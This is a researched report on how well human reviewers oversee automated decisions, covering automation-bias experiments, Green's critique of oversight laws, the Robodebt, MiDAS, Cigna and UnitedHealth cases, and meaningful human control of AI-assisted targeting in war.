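The hotline workers could easily check the score against independent information in the records and in what the caller had said. The physicians in Qazi's trial also had independent information, including the woman's blood test, but they had to work out a diagnosis from it, and the AI's argument gave them an excuse not to. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. An officer can easily verify a benefits program's income figure against a bank statement, but a loan officer has nothing comparable to check a credit score against.

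Having more time helps reviewers catch errors, but it isn't enough. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure or a high workload. It adds that when AI reduces clinicians' workload, this may be partly because they check its output less carefully. In the résumé experiment, participants had an average of 48 seconds for each candidate. But the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, and wrong suggestions still misled them.

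Reviewers also need the right kind of **feedback**. The bank and personnel staff whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they could not judge the AI because they never learned how decisions turned out. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. The physicians who tested the useless drug got plenty of feedback, but too little about untreated patients. A benefits office would similarly learn more from re-examining a random sample of decisions than from complaints alone, because tenants complain only when they notice something wrong.

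Finally, reviewers need **authority to override the system without being penalised for it**. The evidence here is thinner, because none of these experiments penalised people for disagreeing with the machine. The hotline shows that a moderate obstacle, such as having to ask a supervisor, doesn't always stop people from correcting errors. But the professionals in Gaudeul's interviews saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a finding that automation bias decreases when people have to answer for their decisions. An organisation can therefore ask reviewers to justify a sample of their approvals as well as their overrides. Nevada's plan to investigate referees who revised its AI's rulings would have put pressure on them only when they disagreed with the AI.

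No study has varied these four conditions separately. The hotline also differs from the laboratories in other ways, including how serious a mistake is, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Testing the remedies

A popular remedy is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's answer. Green cites two earlier studies in which this improved decisions, but it did not help in the heart sound trial. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 participants, so the gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but a good reason not to write the technique into law as a proven safeguard.

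Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues repeated their earlier design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again planting errors in three of six suggestions. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each suggestion, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw only the suggestions.

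The trial did not test the two kinds of information separately, but another experiment suggests which one helped. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. An officer can't tell which refusals to examine from an overall figure such as "95% accurate", but can if told that the system is often wrong about lodgers.

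The traffic light relies on other machines to find the first machine's errors, so if they all make the same mistake, the light will be green. A physician who trusts the light may then be more confident in a wrong answer than one who has no light.

Explaining an automated system's output has often failed to help reviewers catch its errors. In the 2023 study of respiratory failure, showing clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians a language model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. Green cites experiments in which explanations even increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

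Wilson, Sim and colleagues had some people take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés. Those people were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This effect is useful but small compared with the influence of the AI's advice.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of which were enacted or proposed laws. Twenty policies restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasised that people keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

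He argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask of them. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a token reviewer. Discretion is of little use if people override the wrong outputs, and requiring "meaningful" involvement does not make them better at choosing which ones to override. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine, which casts doubt on the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias.

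Green's more serious charge is that such policies make faulty systems look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a program called COMPAS that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, but let judges consider its scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score may not change any sentence, there is no point in showing it to the judge, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries remain.

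He also argues that oversight policies shift blame downwards, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the detectives' sloppy work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the system was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need experimental evidence that they could do the job, first from lay people and then from practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have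 to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring the reviewers after launch.

If decisions need little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green thinks the algorithm should make most of them, and that too much human involvement could make them worse. A well-tested version of the housing benefit program might meet both conditions.

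One objection is that Green gives up on reviewers too quickly. He mentions the Allegheny study but sets it against a larger body of discouraging evidence, much of it from experiments. If review works when reviewers have the right information and enough authority, lawmakers could require those conditions. Green could largely agree, since his proposal allows human review wherever an agency can show that it works. The remaining disagreement is about who has to prove that review works, and the recent medical trials support putting that burden on the agency.

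Green defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. Gaube and colleagues accept his point that people may be unable to oversee some systems, but their definition includes systemic oversight, which could detect hiring bias that no single résumé reveals. They also distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the machine could alone. Even if the evidence shows that people fall short of the third level, they may still be useful for taking over when a system fails.

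The law professor Nicholson Price would rely on individual reviewers even less than Green would. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants developers and regulators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that it can serve places where clinicians are scarce. Experts would then make spot checks and audit random samples. This approach avoids relying on doctors to catch errors they often miss, but some patients will be harmed before an audit finds the problem.

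Green's own plan has a weakness at the approval stage. If a human signature can make a faulty algorithm look safe, a city council's vote can too, especially if the councillors do not understand the evidence. The plan would also take time and money, so he limits it to high-stakes uses.

Neely proposes putting known errors into reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch, a simpler check that could supply some of the evidence Green wants. For example, a council could add 50 test files with wrong refusals to its officers' workload over a year. If the officers corrected 20, the council could estimate that they catch about 40% of such errors, give or take 14 percentage points. It would also need to include correct refusals, to find out how many of those the officers wrongly overturn.

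## What happened when agencies and insurers cut human review?

Australia's welfare department and Michigan's unemployment agency stopped having staff check a computer's findings before acting on them. The Australian department raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and the Michigan agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of fraud. Both cases ended in official findings and payments to the victims. Two American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, kept doctors in the process, but patients have sued both, alleging that the doctors added little or nothing. Neither lawsuit had reached trial by December 2026.

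A reviewer with enough time and authority might have caught many of the mistakes in these cases. But where the rule itself was unlawful or wrong, a reviewer who applied it carefully would have reached the same wrong result.

### Robodebt: how averaging created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, it relied heavily on "income averaging", which was neither accurate nor lawful as the department used it.

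Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. The tax office's records showed only how much an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a full year. The scheme divided that total by the number of fortnights and assumed the person had earned the average in every one. The department then calculated a debt from the difference between the averaged income and the income the person had reported, as the social policy professor Peter Whiteford explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

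Suppose a casual waitress is on a catering firm's books all year but gets no shifts from July to December. She claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (The real rules are similar but more complicated.) In January, the firm starts giving her shifts worth $1,200 a fortnight, and she stops claiming. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But the tax record shows earnings of $15,600 for the year, an average of $600 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

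| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| July to December (13 fortnights on benefit) | She earned nothing and correctly received $500 a fortnight | She earned $600 a fortnight and should have received only $250 |
| January to June (13 fortnights off benefit) | She earned $1,200 a fortnight and claimed nothing | She earned $600 a fortnight and claimed nothing |
| Debt for the year | $0 | 13 × $250 = $3,250 |

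The method works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Whiteford points out in Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He adds that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Robodebt therefore penalised people for the irregular earnings that other policies had encouraged.

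### What officers had checked before

The department had compared tax records with recipients' reports for years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post that quotes the commission's report at length, describes how a mismatch once led only to a manual review. An officer could ask the recipient and the employer for payslips and work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. Officers sometimes used averages, but as a last resort. The work was slow, and the department investigated about 20,000 people a year.

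Robodebt automated the comparison, the calculation and the letters, and by late 2016 the department was contacting about 20,000 people a week. It told them to confirm or correct the income figure online. According to Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group, officers could no longer contact recipients to ask what they had earned. If someone did not respond, the department assumed the average was correct and raised a debt.

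This moved the burden of proof. A government that says someone owes it money normally has to show why. Under Robodebt, the waitress would have had to show that she owed nothing, perhaps with five-year-old payslips from a firm that had since closed. If she had moved house and never seen the letter, her failure to reply would have counted against her.

An officer with the waitress's payslips would have seen within minutes that she earned nothing before January, so the old manual check would have stopped individual debts like hers. But the averaging rule was also unlawful. Because the law sets benefits by fortnightly income, an annual average cannot prove a debt on its own, even when it gives the right amount. If the department had kept an officer on every case but told them to rely on averages, a conscientious officer would still have approved her debt.

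Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would require a change in the law. The senior officials and ministers who designed and approved Robodebt were therefore best placed to prevent it. There was no responsibility gap, because they chose the rule and could have known what was wrong with it.

### Four years to stop it, and longer to repair the damage

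*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began to overturn debts based on averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says there were many such decisions, but the scheme continued until 2019.

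One reason is that each decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and the department did not appeal them to the higher level, where decisions were published. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, real-time oversight worked for people who appealed, but systemic oversight failed. In November 2019, the department stopped raising debts solely from averages and conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid.

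By then, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts. In 2020, the government cancelled the debts, promised refunds and agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after the royal commission had uncovered new evidence.

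The commission reported in July 2023. In his statement that day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also criticised bodies outside the department that people might have expected to catch the problem, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office.

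The Robodebt Royal Commission called for genuine consultation with the staff who deal with recipients when an agency designs a new program, and for better ways to report problems afterwards. It also recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. These measures would restore some of the information the department lost when it stopped checking cases by hand. For example, officers who regularly phoned employers would soon learn that casual workers don't earn the same amount every fortnight.

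Establishing individual responsibility took even longer. In April 2025, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) began investigating people the royal commission had referred to it. It published its report in March 2026, more than ten years after the scheme started.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without a person

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system decided both whether someone qualified for benefits and whether a recipient had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

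MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated a discrepancy as possible fraud, but it caused some of the discrepancies itself. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks, so a person who lost a job halfway through a quarter might appear to have earned wages while on benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake by averaging income over a longer period.

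The system then sent the person multiple-choice questions, including one about whether they had intentionally given false information. The questions often went to an online account that the person no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, or if the answer matched its criteria for fraud, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency could demand the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount. Someone who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

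An employee who phoned the claimant and the employer could have cleared up many of these discrepancies. But the rule was also wrong, because fraud requires intent, and neither a discrepancy nor an unanswered message shows intent. An employee following the same rule would have accused many of the same people.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that 93% of those the state re-examined were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this error rate applied to findings made by the computer. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar rate of 92% among appealed cases. The 93% figure is better evidence about the system as a whole, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't.

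A fuller state review in 2017 showed that 85% of the about 40,000 fraud findings the computer had made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the about 22,600 in which an employee had taken some part. The difference suggests that employees prevented many errors, but cases were not assigned at random, and employees may have received easier ones. The high error rate even with employees involved is consistent with the laboratory evidence on reviewers.

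The computer made fraud findings on its own for almost two years. In autumn 2015, the agency said that employees would start double-checking them. The change did not help people who had already been accused, many of whom had missed the deadline to appeal. Open Minds reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to give the accused adequate notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Appeals are a poor way to find a system's errors when people depend on that same system to learn that they need to appeal.

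Claimants sued in 2015, and the state refunded about $21 million in 2017. The state argued that it was immune from claims for damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for a violation of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes someone's property. The state settled for $20 million later that year, nine years after MiDAS began. In December 2023, the agency was still planning to replace its technology from that period (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

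Michigan also changed its law so that the agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently whether the person acted intentionally. This requirement is stricter than a ban on "solely" automated decisions because it specifies what the employee must determine.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

Cigna's PxDx process (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks bills for certain tests and treatments after the patient has received them. Software checks whether the diagnosis on the bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a Cigna doctor who can sign the denial.

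In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The benefits officer had 84 seconds for each refusal, 70 times as long. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds.

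PxDx also made it worthwhile to deny cheaper claims. A conventional denial goes through a nurse and a doctor and can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. The cost of human review had thus protected patients even when nobody reviewed their claims, and PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx that it had been paying for without review. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

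Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. According to Cigna, nobody loses treatment, because the check happens after treatment, and in-network patients should not receive a bill. The company also says the process involves no algorithms or AI.

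Much of this is compatible with what ProPublica reported. The 94% figure doesn't measure how carefully doctors look at the other 6%. PxDx may not involve AI, but a fixed rule that matches codes still makes the decision automated if the doctor's signature is a formality. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

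One patient's experience suggests that more time would not have been enough. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test.

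The second Cigna doctor had van Terheyden's records, and presumably more than 1.2 seconds to read them, but still reached the wrong answer, probably because the criterion the doctor applied made little allowance for a first diagnosis. But when a claim has a simple coding mistake, a doctor who opened the file would probably see the right diagnosis at once.

Doctors at Cigna have also complained of having too little time for more complex reviews. A later ProPublica article, republished by the campaign group PNHP, reports that a company dashboard listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. A former medical director recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the job well in that time.

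### The Cigna lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of the case proceed. The patients' health plans said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' use of the PxDx algorithm met this requirement. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading because, in his view, a plan that promises a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide while the director only "pushes the button".

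At this stage, the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found that three of the six patients had blamed PxDx for denials made through a different process, a mistake people can easily make when a denial letter is their only evidence.

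A fourth patient, Abdulhussein Abbas, left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). The two who remain want to represent everyone in a similar position. Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the patients' request to do so was due on 29 October 2026 and Cigna's answer is due on 11 January 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. If the patients can show how long doctors spent on each claim and what was on their screens, the courts may settle whether the reviews were more than a formality.

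### UnitedHealth: what patients allege about nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the federal health cover older Americans are entitled to. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict for patients in skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after leaving hospital. The program compares a new patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the new patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

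The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. His family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to end coverage.

The lawsuit is the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, explains that this is the alleged share of *appealed* denials that were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980 denials. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the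 error rate for all denials could be much lower than 90%, though it could still be high.

High reversal rates are also common elsewhere. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. This overall reversal rate is worrying in itself, but it means that a high rate doesn't show that a particular algorithm was at fault.

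A more telling allegation is that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program had predicted, and that employees who missed it risked discipline, according to internal documents that Potter describes. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could extend one stay but would have to shorten another to compensate. Either way, such a target would discourage employees from overriding the program, even if they had plenty of time and could see that it was wrong.

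### What investigators and the court have established

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and no court has decided whether it does. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) settles only which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the program, so the increase doesn't show whether the program or the new company caused it.

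The surviving claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and patients say the company broke this promise. The court dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them.

In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict program works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how it rewarded and disciplined the relevant staff, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the program's source code or the medical guidelines behind it. The trial could show who really made the decisions without showing how accurate the predictions were.

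UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of medical directors and care coordinators were involved in decisions to end coverage. The case will probably depend on whether they were free to disagree with the program. A prediction based on similar patients can easily miss one patient's complication. A doctor who examined that patient and had the authority to extend the stay could have corrected the prediction. If UnitedHealth is right, doctors were already making such corrections.

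The two sides are still arguing about the scope of the case. In August, the patients opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence about the premiums they had paid (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), they have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider group, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after they sued. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

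Delay does more harm here than in the Cigna case. Cigna could repay van Terheyden his $350, but a patient who goes home too early may lose the chance to recover properly, and a later payment can't restore it.

### How lawmakers responded

HealthLeaders reports that the ProPublica investigation prompted inquiries in both houses of Congress. States moved faster to change the law. California already required that a licensed physician or other qualified health professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. Since January 2025, the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act has explicitly applied it to insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software. The software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It must also take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may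 not rely solely on group data.

The Act's wording is broad enough to apply even if an insurer says its software only matches codes. Its ban on relying solely on group data also addresses the main worry about programs like nH Predict. But federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, and from applying their insurance laws to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, so the Act would not help many of the patients in these cases.

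The law also sets no minimum time for a review. A qualified doctor who signs denials in batches might comply on paper, and a regulator would have to check the insurer's records to detect this. Arizona came closer to addressing the problem in 2025 by requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgment. Maryland, Nebraska and Texas also restricted insurers' use of AI or automated systems that year.

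Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Medicare's administrators later explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long someone will need care, but may not end the care based on that prediction alone.

In January 2026, they also began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Until then, traditional Medicare had seldom required prior authorisation, with fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023 compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage, according to Potter. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers six states and runs until the end of 2031. It applies to a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin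 substitutes and some knee operations. Technology companies use AI to help assess the requests, but only a qualified clinician can refuse one. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. They can also skip prior authorisation, but then face a review before Medicare pays them.

The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse requests, including valid ones that a doctor may not bother to resubmit. Medicare says it will audit their decisions and adjust their payments for quality, which should reduce the temptation if the audits are frequent enough. Still, the clinician who is supposed to correct the AI's mistakes works for a company that can earn more when a refusal stands. That clinician may have enough time, information and authority but lack the intention to protect the patient, which is the fourth of Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

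## How much control do humans keep over AI-assisted targeting in war?

An air strike can't be appealed the way a patient can appeal an insurer's refusal, so people have to exercise any control before the weapon hits. Armies and their suppliers usually say that a person still makes the final decision. That may well be true in the two most disputed recent cases, Israel's Lavender target lists in Gaza and the American Maven system in the 2026 war on Iran. It is much less clear what that person knew about the target, or whether they had a realistic chance to reject it.

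Governments have argued for more than ten years about what human control of weapons requires. In September 2026 they agreed on a phrase for it, but in November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. The phrase applies to weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, so it may not cover systems like Lavender and Maven, which suggest targets to people.

### Meaningful human control

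The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on UK policy. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 wanted it to explain what that meant, because even a soldier who switches on a machine and lets it search for targets for a week has a little control. The group asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. In a second paper that year, it added that a commander should know why a particular object had been suggested as a target and what the attack would do to the surrounding area.

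Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, began with two cases that they expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine uses force without any human control. In the other, a person presses "fire" whenever a computer tells them to, with no real understanding of what is happening. They concluded that control requires four things:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
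- accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings;
- human judgment at the right time, with a chance to intervene;
- people who must answer for the result.

How much control humans keep depends largely on what counts as one attack. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, requires the people who plan and decide on attacks to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. A commander who orders a strike on one radar station can do all this for that station. If she approves "every radar in the province until Friday" and calls it one attack, her single judgment has to cover places she has never looked at. Roff and Moyes warned that autonomous weapons could broaden what counts as one attack in this way.

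### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave a more exact definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They translated this into two conditions for machines.

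The first is **tracking**. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One test is whether the system's behaviour would change if one of those reasons changed. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy radar, but not while an ambulance is parked beside it. A missile that homes in on radar signals will strike whether or not the ambulance is there, so it tracks her reason for attacking but not her reason for holding back. She could improve tracking without changing the missile, for example by using it only against radars on warships far out at sea.

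The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer who knows the software but thinks its use is not her responsibility does not meet this condition, and neither does an officer who accepts responsibility for software he does not understand. If they are the only people involved, the condition is not met and there may be a responsibility gap.

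Neither condition requires a human in the loop. A weapon that nobody supervises could in principle satisfy both if people had confined it tightly enough, and an officer who approves everything adds nothing to tracking. The account explains why an officer's signature is weak evidence of control. The account is harder to use as a legal rule, because someone still has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how closely a machine must follow them.

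### The American standard

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships.

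American diplomats explained the choice of the word "judgment" in a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva. They pointed out that an operator could control every function of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, pressing the button by reflex each time it recommended a strike. This is a good argument, and it describes rubber-stamping exactly. But a commander may also have the opposite problem, judging carefully before launching a weapon and then being unable to stop it when a school bus appears.

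The directive does not give "appropriate" a fixed meaning. The US holds that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

The 2023 revision kept the central phrase, but the United States has since taken a harder line in diplomacy. It voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against a similar one in 2025. In March 2026, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint listed the United States and Russia among the states that opposed new binding rules because they thought existing law was enough.

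### What the Geneva talks were trying to define

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on "elements of an instrument", a neutral term for text that might or might not become a treaty.

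GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would prohibit using such a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed that a responsible chain of command assess the legal questions. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, and people would have to be able to deactivate it in time or build in a way for it to disable itself. They would also have to limit its targets, area of operation, running time and number of attacks.

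Suppose an army wants a drone to find and destroy rocket launchers. Under these measures, officers might confine it to a valley ten kilometres long for two hours, allow it three attacks, and keep the ability to recall it. They would not approve each shot, but they would have decided in advance how much harm the drone could do before a person checked on it again.

WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, reported that more than 40 states backed negotiations based on the draft when the March 2026 session began, and more than 70 by the end of the week.

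### Judgment, control, and which comes first

At the last session, which began on 31 August, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows why delegates spent hours on this. Israel supported the change because it thought the original phrase, read as a single idea, suggested that a person must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. In its view, people could exercise judgment through the weapon's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Pakistan objected that if only the judgment was called human, a reader might conclude that a machine could supply the control.

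A more important dispute was over whether a judgment made in advance is enough. The chair's text allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the expected effects that the attack would comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate warned that a state could then satisfy the rule by making that determination in good faith, even if it could do little or nothing to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway argued that the law sometimes requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, so they must still be able to act on a new judgment.

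In the rocket-launcher example, an officer might check at noon that the valley is free of civilians, only for refugees to arrive at one o'clock. If an advance judgment is enough, she has met the standard as long as her noon check was reasonable. On the Norwegian and Pakistani view, she also needs a way to respond to the refugees' arrival. The recall signal would be enough, and a shorter mission would have made her less likely to need it.

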